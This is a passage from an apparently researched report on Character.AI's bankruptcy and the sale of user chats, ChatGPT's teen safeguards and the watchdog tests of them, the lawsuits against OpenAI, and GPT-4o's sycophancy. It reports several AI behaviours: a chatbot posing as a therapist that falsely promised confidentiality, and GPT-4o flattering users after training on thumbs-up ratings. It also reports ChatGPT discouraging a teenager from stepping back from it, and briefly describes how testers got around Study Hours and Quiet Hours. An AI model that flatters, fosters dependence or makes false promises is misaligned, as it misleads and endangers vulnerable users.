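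The costs alone would probably have been enough to bankrupt Character.AI. The figures below come from a declaration by its chief executive, Colin Adams, as the news site 404 Media reported them. The 2026 averages are the totals for January to August divided by eight.

| Item | Amount per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | about $7 million |
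| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | about $2.5 million |
| Revenue from all sources, best month ever | $5.3 million |
| Loss, as of August 2026 | $8–9 million |

The company's revenue in its best month would not have covered its computing bill, even after it had halved that bill. The ban on teenagers can't explain much of the gap either. If minors had brought in a tenth of that month's revenue, losing them would have cost the company about $530,000 a month, or around 6% of the loss, but it would also have saved the cost of running their conversations. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company itself said the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

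Legal pressure could still have hastened the bankruptcy. Koebler points out that other AI companies also spend heavily, but they keep raising money from investors or can draw on advertising profits. Investors may have been less willing to support a company that families were suing over their children's deaths. A deal with Google gave them another reason to stay away. In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google rehired both founders and licensed the company's technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion. *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups* (McKim, 2026) describes this as an unusual way of acquiring a company. Much of the money went to shareholders, including the founders, and Character.AI had to continue without the people who had built its models.

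### Selling the chats

When two consumer groups tested Character.AI, a chatbot posing as a therapist promised that "anything you share here stays just between you and me." In the bankruptcy, the company offered the app and its users' conversations for sale. The conversations were linked to profiles, internet addresses and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

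The states reacted much faster than they had with Meta. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers* that Oregon and other states intervened on 14 October, two days after the bankruptcy filing. But the company's standard sale contract left out all nine conditions that thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia had set for handling the data, as Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. The states and a Justice Department official also asked for an independent privacy ombudsman to advise the court. The judge did not require one on 30 October, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), but the court ordered the appointment in November.

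The first bidder for Character.AI's app made it easier for states to argue against the sale. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was formed on 13 November, one day before Character.AI chose its $10 million bid to open the auction. Character.AI asked to keep the bidder's backer secret. The proposed contract neither required the buyer to keep existing privacy protections nor limited its use of the data. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, arguing that Character.AI had promised not to sell users' information. The company maintained that its privacy policy allowed the transfer. The judge accepted the opening bid only on condition that Character.AI name the backer. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) identifies it as Octave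 Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid of more than $32 million. About $24.7 million of that was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney, which had demanded in 2025 that Character.AI stop using Disney characters, agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent but non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's technology and for some of its legal claims. Disney also said it would hire most of the staff.

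In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said it would transfer adults' chats to the new owner, but no under-18 accounts or associated data. This looks like a concession to the states, which had asked for it less than two weeks earlier. It doesn't seem to have put off bidders, since the cash offered for the app rose from $10 million to about $24.7 million. Minors' accounts were probably worth little to a buyer anyway, because minors could no longer chat.

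The concession leaves out anyone who gave a false age. It may also leave out people who were 15 when they confided in a chatbot and are now 18, which is why the states had asked the court to protect chats that users wrote as minors. The buyer also gets AI models that the company may have trained on such chats. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built the models, since deleting a conversation does not remove what a model has learned from it. He cites two cases in which the FTC made companies destroy algorithms built with improperly obtained data. But those companies had agreed to the orders in settlements, and a bankruptcy judge must also consider the creditors. Destroying the models would reduce the sale price and leave less for everyone with a claim, including injured users.

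By 5 December the court had not approved either sale. It had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

### Who pays after a bankruptcy

Pressure from parents and attorneys general probably ended open-ended chat for many teenagers, but the app never closed. Adults can still use it, and if the court approves the sale, a new owner will run it with the same characters and chat histories. The company collapsed mostly because of high computing costs.

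Much of the evidence supports a darker reading, that bankruptcy let the technology continue while limiting what victims can recover. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) states that the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". A buyer on those terms generally does not take on lawsuits over the previous owner's conduct, so people with claims must seek payment from the sale proceeds. The two winning bids include about $44.7 million in cash, which is less than the company's known debts even before it pays its bankruptcy lawyers, and secured lenders are paid before injured users. Bankruptcy also freezes most private lawsuits against a company. A state can usually continue a consumer protection case, but it has to seek payment of any penalty alongside the other creditors.

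These rules protect the buyer, but they may also help the victims. If the buyer had to take on every old claim, it might have offered much less or nothing, leaving the victims with a share of a worthless company. The new owner will still be responsible for any new harm it causes, and the state laws on companion chatbots will apply to it. The states argue that it must keep the safeguards those laws require. The families who settled in January did better than later claimants are likely to, because they had also sued Google.

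The effect on other founders is more worrying. Garcia sued after Google's $2.7 billion deal had gone through, and the bankruptcy does not by itself take back any of that money. The losses fell mainly on the creditors and on whoever still owned shares in 2026. This differs from Dean Ball's example of a disaster too large for any company to pay for, because in 2024 the owners received many times what the business fetched two years later. Founders who expect to sell before anyone sues have less reason to fear a lawsuit, unless they are personally liable. Kentucky's case against Shazeer and De Freitas could change that, but the state would have to prove that they, and not only their company, broke the law.

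## ChatGPT and teenagers: parental controls, watchdog tests and state lawsuits

Unlike Character.AI, OpenAI never banned teenagers from its chatbot. ChatGPT helps with algebra as well as loneliness, so a ban would take away much more than role-play, and it would affect more people. NBC Palm Springs (2026) cites a Pew survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers used chatbots every day, and ChatGPT was the most popular. OpenAI promised parents that it would make ChatGPT safer for their children. By October 2026, a watchdog had tested those promises and eight states had sued over them.

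### The Raine lawsuit and the parental controls

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product. They allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If that is right, the company would only have had to extend a precaution it already had.

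OpenAI disputes the family's account. It has told the court that Adam broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. But on the day of the lawsuit, it conceded in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first and, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented, so repeatedly urging a user to seek help doesn't rule out a dangerous answer.

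In the same post, OpenAI promised parental controls "soon". A week later it promised them within a month, and it released them on 29 September, 34 days after the Raines sued.

The lawsuit and the publicity around similar cases probably led OpenAI to release the parental controls sooner, even if it would have released such controls eventually. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), the company wrote that it had begun building family features earlier that year. This is plausible, since 34 days is a short time to design, build and test a system that contacts parents in an emergency. But OpenAI acknowledged in its August post that it had planned to write about users in crisis only after its next major update, and that "recent heartbreaking cases" had changed its mind.

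Others were pressing OpenAI too. FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds* describes an earlier test by another watchdog, the Center for Countering Digital Hate. OpenAI also consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware about the controls. Both had unusual influence at the time because they were reviewing the company's plan to restructure as a more conventional business.

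To use the controls, a parent must link their own ChatGPT account to the teenager's. Either can send the invitation, and the other must accept it. The parent can then block ChatGPT at certain hours and turn off its voice, memory or image features. If OpenAI's software detects signs that the teenager may be thinking of self-harm, a small team reviews the case and may alert the parent by email, text message and phone notification. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) warns that the safeguards are "not foolproof". A teenager can also unlink the accounts at any time, though OpenAI then tells the parent.

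### Protection that does not wait for a parent

These controls did nothing for a teenager whose parents had never heard of them. OpenAI's next two changes relied less on parents.

| Change | What it does | What a parent must do |
|---|---|---|
| Parental controls, September 2025 | Lets parents restrict features and hours, and alerts them to possible self-harm | Link accounts with the teenager's agreement and choose settings |
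| Age prediction, January 2026 | Estimates who is under 18 and limits violent images, sexual role-play and similar material | Nothing |
| ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | Adds tutoring, homework and break reminders, limits on friend-like language, and alerts about eating disorders | Nothing for the default limits; link accounts to receive alerts or set study times |

Age prediction relies on how long an account has existed, when and how someone uses it, and the age they gave. An adult mistaken for a teenager can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, the company that Character.AI also used. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI first said it would treat users as under 18 whenever it was unsure of their age. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) made a softer commitment to "a safer experience" in doubtful cases. It gave no error rate, so parents could not judge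 how many teenagers the system would miss.

OpenAI published the plan three weeks after the Raines sued and five days after the FTC began its inquiry. It had already been adding protections for users it knew to be minors, so trying to identify other minors was a natural next step. The lawsuit may have made that step more urgent, but no public evidence shows that OpenAI took it because of the lawsuit.

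OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced the third change on 18 August. ChatGPT for Teens consists of settings within ChatGPT that turn on for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the system judges to be under 18. Much of it already existed, including the parental controls and Study mode, which gives hints and asks questions instead of solving the problem. Parents could now set Study Hours, during which new chats start in that mode.

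By then OpenAI was under much heavier pressure. In June, 42 attorneys general had subpoenaed records on its treatment of minors and other subjects. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports that the subpoena came about a week after OpenAI confidentially filed to go public. A company seeking a valuation near $1 trillion has a strong reason to look safe before investors read about its lawsuits. OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

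### Four thousand prompts

Common Sense Media, which helped organise the 2020 boycott of Facebook, runs a testing body called the Youth AI Safety Institute. Its staff tested ChatGPT in July and early August on accounts registered to teenagers, so after the launch they could send the same prompts again and compare the answers. The institute published the results on 7 October in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them before the launch. They used both free and paid accounts, only some of which were linked to a parent's account.

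One experiment tested how long a teenager would have to talk about a crisis before ChatGPT alerted a parent. The testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each one to a parent's, and posed as a 14-year-old with suicidal thoughts, a 13-year-old who was cutting herself, and two older girls with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and no parent received an alert, although every conversation included an explicit disclosure.

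Alerts did arrive in a longer series of tests. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts from the linked account of a supposed 13-year-old. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 541 of them called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline. The parent got two alerts, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, the testers sent 450 prompts from another such account, 251 of them serious enough for a crisis resource. The parent again got two alerts, this time within an hour of testing on those subjects. Neither alert gave the time of the conversation, and no more arrived as testing continued.

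The Youth AI Safety Institute concluded that alerts depend on weeks of worrying conversations, not on how serious a single conversation is. OpenAI's simpler explanation is that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts, and that most of the tests may have ended before then. This would also explain why the older accounts produced alerts and the new ones did not.

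The institute replied that some of its new accounts had been linked for more than three hours, but it did not publish how many. If ten accounts failed after that delay, the finding is strong, but if only two did, the failures may have been due to chance.

OpenAI's explanation still means that a parent who discovers the controls on the evening they become worried about a child may get no alerts until after the child has gone to bed. OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to a help page only after the institute showed it a draft of the report. The correction usefully informs parents about the delay but doesn't make the alerts work any faster.

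### Answers to a teenager in crisis

ChatGPT's own reply matters more than an alert when no parent has linked an account. The institute compared the answers to 201 prompts that its psychiatrists thought called for a crisis resource, all sent from linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds:

| What the answer included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
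| Any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The fall in "any crisis resource" was about six prompts, which could easily be chance. The fall in answers naming a hotline is harder to dismiss as chance, especially for prompts about depression, where the share dropped from 63% before the launch to 3% afterwards. For prompts about substance use, it rose from 4% to 58%. ChatGPT also almost stopped asking whether the teenager was safe or had taken anything, which a clinician would ask to judge how urgent the danger was.

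It isn't clear that ChatGPT for Teens caused any of this. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between July and September, and the institute acknowledges that its tests cannot separate the two effects. OpenAI says its own larger dataset shows an increase in hotlines displayed to users under 18. Both claims could be true. The institute counted how often ChatGPT answered a fixed set of prompts with a hotline, while the number of hotlines OpenAI displays could rise just because more teenagers talk to ChatGPT about a crisis.

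Reviewers thought much of the advice was sound. ChatGPT refused to give a girl with an eating disorder a minimum number of calories, and repeatedly told her to speak to her mother and see a doctor. It generally did not give methods of self-harm, and it refused explicit sexual role-play.

OpenAI did worse at keeping its promise to make ChatGPT sound less like a friend. Testers repeated 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and similar subjects, and most of the new answers were much like the old ones. When a tester said her friends worried about how much she talked to ChatGPT, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

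Other safeguards were easy to get around. Study Hours puts "@study" at the start of each message. A teenager can delete it, and when testers did, ChatGPT completed every assignment. With Study mode off, a homework reminder usually appeared, but ChatGPT still did the homework all 80 times. Quiet Hours locked the app more firmly, but testers got around it by changing the time zone on their device. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI made Study Hours flexible on purpose, after consulting teenagers and education experts. That choice is defensible, but parents who set a study schedule may reasonably expect ChatGPT to enforce it.

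ChatGPT's age prediction also failed to recognise the testers as teenagers. Over seven days, they used accounts registered to 19-year-olds, sent about 1,000 prompts about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and told ChatGPT they were 13. ChatGPT mentioned their age in its replies but left them in the adult version. OpenAI told Fried that a prediction can take up to two weeks, that the system deliberately relies on more than the age a user gives, and that users get some extra protection while they wait.

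A seven-day test can't show what the system would have done on day 14. But by OpenAI's account, a child who lies about their birthday may go two weeks without the full protections. This delay seems to conflict with the company's 2025 promise to treat users as under 18 when it was unsure of their age, since a user who says she is 13 on an account registered to an adult surely gives it reason to be unsure.

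### The rating and who paid for it

The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18, the worst of its five ratings, and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until independent tests showed the safeguards worked. The institute singles out five severe harms, including suicide and disordered eating, rather than averaging its results. For each, it expects a chatbot to offer help in at least 95% of the cases that need it. ChatGPT missed that threshold for three of the five. On suicide and self-harm, it provided a crisis resource 88% of the time before and after the launch.

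A strict threshold makes sense when a mistake could lead to a death. But OpenAI could fix Study Hours, age prediction and the alerts and still get the same rating, so the label is less useful to a parent choosing a chatbot than a crash-test score is to someone choosing a car. In November 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) judged ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI all unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support. That is an important warning, but it doesn't help parents find the least risky chatbot.

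The ratings also do not show whether ChatGPT improved over time. Common Sense Media rated it a moderate risk in summer 2025, a high risk that October, after OpenAI introduced the parental controls, and an unacceptable risk a year later. The institute had added harder tests in between, and it says the results do not directly measure how the product changed.

ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Associated Press the findings were inaccurate. It also says that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. The Youth AI Safety Institute discloses this funding on the page for its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) and says that it alone controls its standards and results. The institute let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors but gave the company no say over the rating.

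OpenAI and Common Sense Media have also been political rivals and then allies. In October 2025 California's governor vetoed a bill backed by Common Sense Media that would have kept many companion chatbots away from minors. The group proposed a ballot measure on children and AI instead, OpenAI proposed a competing one, and in January 2026 they merged the two. Common Sense Media had also advised OpenAI on its parental controls and called them "a good starting point" in a quotation it supplied for the announcement.

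Money and cooperation of this kind would normally make a watchdog gentler, so the harsh October rating is some evidence that OpenAI had not bought its approval. But this is only one rating, and funding may have more effect on which products the institute tests or how long it waits to publish. Common Sense Media also campaigns for stricter laws, and alarming results help its case. Car insurers, who pay for crash tests, save money when cars get safer, but a chatbot developer that funds its own critic has no such interest in a harsh result.

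The best protection against either bias is letting others repeat the tests. The institute describes its characters, quotes many prompts and gives the dates and account types. It would strengthen its case by also stating when it linked each account.

### Suing over the promises

A week after the rating, on 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They coordinated the suits and share lawyers, and long passages are identical. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were not.

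This gives the states an easier case than the Raines have. To win damages for Adam's death, his parents must show that ChatGPT helped cause it, and OpenAI can argue that other things in his life were responsible. A state that sues for deception generally has to show that a company's claims would mislead an ordinary customer, and it can often win penalties without proving that any particular child was hurt. Any announcement in which OpenAI reassured parents is therefore possible evidence. The states even cite the app's age rating of 12 or 13 and over as misleading about its safety.

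Besides deception, the complaints allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others. Several accuse OpenAI of unlawfully collecting children's data. According to *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the states also claim that the company created a public nuisance, a legal term for endangering the health or safety of the community. They want penalties, damages, changes to ChatGPT and restrictions on AI models that can improve themselves. The last demand has little to do with teenagers and reflects the same alarm about OpenAI's agents that later led California to sue over the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

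OpenAI replied that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. This may well be true, but it doesn't rebut a charge of deception, because a company can mislead parents about a product even if the product is safer than its rivals'.

The institute's test probably came too late to shape the complaints, which eight states had to coordinate, but the states' lawyers can use it now. Its most useful finding for them may be that parents received no notice of when each feature became available. OpenAI announced the eating-disorder alerts on 18 August but did not turn them on until 10 September. In its defence, OpenAI can point to its warnings that no system is perfect and to a help page that describes Study Hours accurately. But courts usually ask what impression a customer would take from the whole message, and a parent is more likely to see the headline than the help page.

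Lawsuits like these could lead companies to promise less instead of making their products safer. The institute credits OpenAI with publishing more about its teenage version than many companies do, including detailed rules for how ChatGPT should treat users under 18. Prosecutors have less to quote against a rival that publishes no such rules. States can reduce this problem by also suing over unsafe design, as they did with Meta, or by requiring every company to publish the same information.

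Florida had made similar claims in a June lawsuit, so courts in nine states may now have to consider many of the same questions. Florida's attorney general had also opened a criminal investigation earlier in the year, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation and Other AI Developments* (2026). The eight newer cases were less than two months old in early December, and their claims are still allegations.

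### The families' cases

Private lawsuits have multiplied since the Raines filed theirs. Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025) describes seven cases that two legal groups filed in California on 6 November 2025. Some came from families of people who had died by suicide. Others came from people who said ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions, and that as a result they had lost money, damaged their reputations or been committed to hospital. Several plaintiffs were adults, so parental controls could not have helped them.

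California has since brought many of the cases, including the Raines', before one judge in San Francisco. According to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, each family keeps its own claim, but they share the work of obtaining documents and arguing over evidence. Sharing this work helps them against a defendant that can afford far more lawyers than any family. It also means that an early ruling, such as one on whether ChatGPT is a product, could affect all the cases. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August the judge, Ethan Schulman, chose the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side. The families are also suing Microsoft.

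Four more people sued in San Francisco on 14 October, and their lawyers expect these cases to join the others. One of the cases concerns the death of a 15-year-old. The day before, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action in federal court over OpenAI's use of children's data.

Some of these claims may be hard to win. In a Florida case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is weaker when the person who died was the user and had told ChatGPT his plans, as the Raines say their son did.

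### The federal inquiry and the first chatbot laws

In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and Elon Musk's xAI to explain how they test chatbots for harm to children, enforce age limits, inform parents and make money from users' attention. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so they did not accuse any company of breaking the law. But the companies had to answer in writing, and the commission could use their answers to decide whom to investigate.

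An inquiry can have an effect before it ends. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that some companies had begun changing their policies to prepare for investigations. This fits what Deng and colleagues found about AI companies and future regulation, although changing a policy does not necessarily make a chatbot safer.

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services. New York also requires companies to remind every user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human. California requires a similar reminder only for users the company knows are minors, and the reminder must also suggest taking a break. Companies in California must also take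 steps to stop chatbots from showing those users sexually explicit images or encouraging them to take part in sexual acts.

California's wording gives companies a reason not to learn their users' ages, because a company has fewer duties to a 13-year-old if it doesn't know her age. Age prediction counters this incentive only if the company acts on what it learns. If ChatGPT tells a user she is 13 but leaves her in the adult version, a court may have to decide whether OpenAI "knows" her age.

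The laws also differ in who can enforce them. In New York, only the attorney general can sue, seeking up to $15,000 a day. California lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement does not depend on a public official. Neither law was written mainly for chatbots that help with homework, and OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is not a companion chatbot. The institute's finding that ChatGPT still talks like a friend would weaken that argument.

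In nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch, the testers saw only two break reminders, both in single conversations of more than 150 messages. They saw none when they split three-hour sessions across several chats. A law that based break reminders on the length of each conversation would not cover a teenager who starts a new one every twenty minutes.

### Parents' choices and developers' duties

There is a good case for leaving some decisions to parents. They know whether their child is a mature 17-year-old who wants help with a college essay or a lonely 13-year-old who stays up all night. Families also disagree about homework, privacy and screen time, so one rule set by a company or legislature will be wrong for many of them. Parental controls don't require adults to prove their age, whereas strict duties towards minors push companies to check everyone's age.

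Few parents use parental controls. Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told a Senate hearing in January 2024 that about 400,000 of Snapchat's roughly 20 million teenage users in the United States, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. *The Washington Post* reported the same month that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had turned on parental supervision by the end of 2022. These figures are old and come from social media, so ChatGPT's could be higher. But ChatGPT's controls also require two accounts and the teenager's consent, and the Youth AI Safety Institute wrote in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that most families don't understand or adopt such tools.

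Even an excellent safeguard can only help the families who use it. If 10% of families link their accounts and the alerts catch half of the crises in those families, parents will get alerts for about 5% of all crises. The figure could be even lower, because parents who set up the controls are probably the ones already paying attention.

Some teenagers are also safer if nobody contacts their parents. The suicidal 14-year-old in the alert test told ChatGPT that her abusive father would hurt her if he found out. In 2025, OpenAI was exploring letting teenagers name another trusted adult as a contact, with their parents' oversight. That might help in some homes, but not if an abusive father has to approve the choice. Fear of an alert could also lead teenagers to stop confiding in ChatGPT, or to confide in a chatbot with no safeguards.

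Duties on developers protect teenagers whose parents do nothing, so they avoid most of these problems but create others. The institute wants ChatGPT to name a hotline in every answer to a serious crisis, yet it found that ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder that did not need one. A company afraid of a lawsuit could add a hotline to every answer, and teenagers would learn to ignore it. Regulators would do better to test whether a chatbot recognises a crisis and responds well than to count how often it gives a phone number.

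Parents can reasonably decide when a teenager uses ChatGPT and whether it may help with homework, provided that the settings do what parents think they do. How ChatGPT responds to a suicidal child should not depend on whether a parent has found the right setting. OpenAI has moved from controls that parents must set up towards limits that apply by default, but those limits are voluntary, so it can also weaken them.

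## ChatGPT's customers: a campaign for an old model and a boycott

The Youth AI Safety Institute wanted ChatGPT to sound less like a friend, but some adults pay for it because it sounds like one. These customers have pressed OpenAI to keep traits that the company's critics call unsafe. Others have left in protest at how the company uses its money and models.

### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that this version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

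The problem came from training. OpenAI has a model write answers to a prompt, scores the answers, and adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that scored well. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into a weak business plan. In this invented example, an honest answer scores 8 out of 10 on OpenAI's main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If users' ratings make up 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.7 to 6.3. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. OpenAI believes that something similar happened, and that several changes, probably including the new signal from users'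 ratings, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks before launch had the same weakness. The company gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used it. The users seemed to like the model. Some of the company's expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the model because of the users' response. The company later said this was the wrong decision.

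After monitoring the model and users' feedback over a weekend, OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. Users' feedback had helped cause the sycophancy as well as expose it. Someone who presses thumbs-up is judging one answer, and may tire of the flattery only after many. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy in future and to hold back a model that behaved badly even if users liked it.

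The earlier version had its own problems. Adam Raine, whose parents' lawsuit concerns GPT-4o, died two weeks before the April update.

### Bringing GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the old model, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Few of OpenAI's critics have ever got what they wanted within a day. Parental controls, for example, came 34 days after the Raines' lawsuit, though this comparison exaggerates the difference because restoring an existing model is much easier than building a system to alert parents.

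OpenAI (2026) said these customers preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style, and needed more time to switch to another model for work such as generating creative ideas. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) adds that some had grown attached to a model known for pleasing people.

A chatbot's warmth can encourage a novelist to keep writing after a clumsy first chapter, and a lonely person may enjoy the conversation. But the same encouragement is dangerous for someone with a delusion that their neighbours are spying on them. Customers may not be able to tell whether the encouragement is helping or harming them, since a person with a delusion usually thinks the chatbot is right to agree. Reading a safety report would not help them tell the difference.

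OpenAI tried to give these customers a replacement they would accept. It says their feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendlier style and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That percentage understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it in August only for paying customers. If the 0.1% refers to the 900 million people who used ChatGPT each week, it comes to about 900,000 people, or nearly 2% of individual subscribers.

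Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold. This time OpenAI did not give way. The company attributed the retirement to low usage and better alternatives, not to safety. The lawsuits over GPT-4o gave it another reason to stop offering the model, but no public evidence shows how much they influenced the decision.

The retirement also applied only to ChatGPT. Businesses could still build products on GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid service for developers, so a determined user could look for another app that ran it. In the same announcement, OpenAI promised to reduce "unnecessary refusals" and preachy answers, and to keep working on a version for adults. Customers had complained about those things too. Some refusals are unnecessary, but a company that responds mainly to complaints will hear much more from people it refused than from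 people a refusal protected.

### Why people joined QuitGPT

The QuitGPT campaign, which asked people to cancel ChatGPT, began before OpenAI's military contract made the campaign famous. Resist and Unsubscribe promoted it in February 2026 as part of a wider campaign against technology companies that it accuses of having too much influence over President Trump. Its page called ChatGPT "Trump's biggest tech donor" and said it helped ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. The donor was OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Everything-PR News' *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) reports that he gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Trump, and another $25 million to a fund that campaigns for lighter regulation of AI.

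Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract on Friday 27 February after refusing to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon contract. It said the Pentagon had accepted limits similar to Anthropic's, but many users didn't believe the limits would hold, or thought OpenAI had taken advantage of a rival's principles.

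Surveillance and autonomous weapons are safety issues, but they mostly threaten people who are not ChatGPT's customers. So some customers were willing to give up a product over harm to other people, which a simple model of self-interested buyers would not predict. But Outlook Business' *‘Cancel ChatGPT' Movement* lists political donations and an alleged link to ICE's screening of job applicants alongside surveillance. In June, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) described a youth-led campaign worried about OpenAI's power, influence and ambitions. OpenAI can't tell from a cancellation which of these reasons lay behind it. None of them is about whether ChatGPT gives dangerous answers, so OpenAI could have satisfied many of the protesters without making the chatbot any safer.

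Some protesters moved to Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, had just given up a Pentagon contract over its principles. But Anthropic had also dropped its pledge on safeguards that same month. A customer who followed only the news about the contract could easily have thought they were choosing the company with the stricter safety commitments overall.

### What the boycott did to OpenAI

The first reaction was large. Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on Saturday 28 February as on the day before, according to the data firm Sensor Tower. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that uninstalls averaged three times their usual level from then until 3 March. One-star reviews of ChatGPT also multiplied. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. It also passed ChatGPT in US downloads for the first time.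 Appfigures, another data firm, estimated that this happened on Saturday (Tech Newsday, *QuitGPT*), while Sensor Tower put it on Monday.

These figures give little indication of how many people left, because Sensor Tower published the changes without the starting number. If 0.1% of users normally delete an app each day, a fourfold increase means only 0.4% do. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell 13% on the Saturday, but many people use it for work or school and take weekends off. Lee puts the number of users only 2% below the previous week's. ChatGPT's mobile audience was also about 60 times as large as Claude's, so a small share of ChatGPT's users was enough to transform Claude's position.

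Monthly figures give a better idea of how long the effect lasted. The table shows each app's share of the Americans who use one of the seven leading chatbot apps on a given day, from Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a series of monthly briefs:

| Month in 2026 | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
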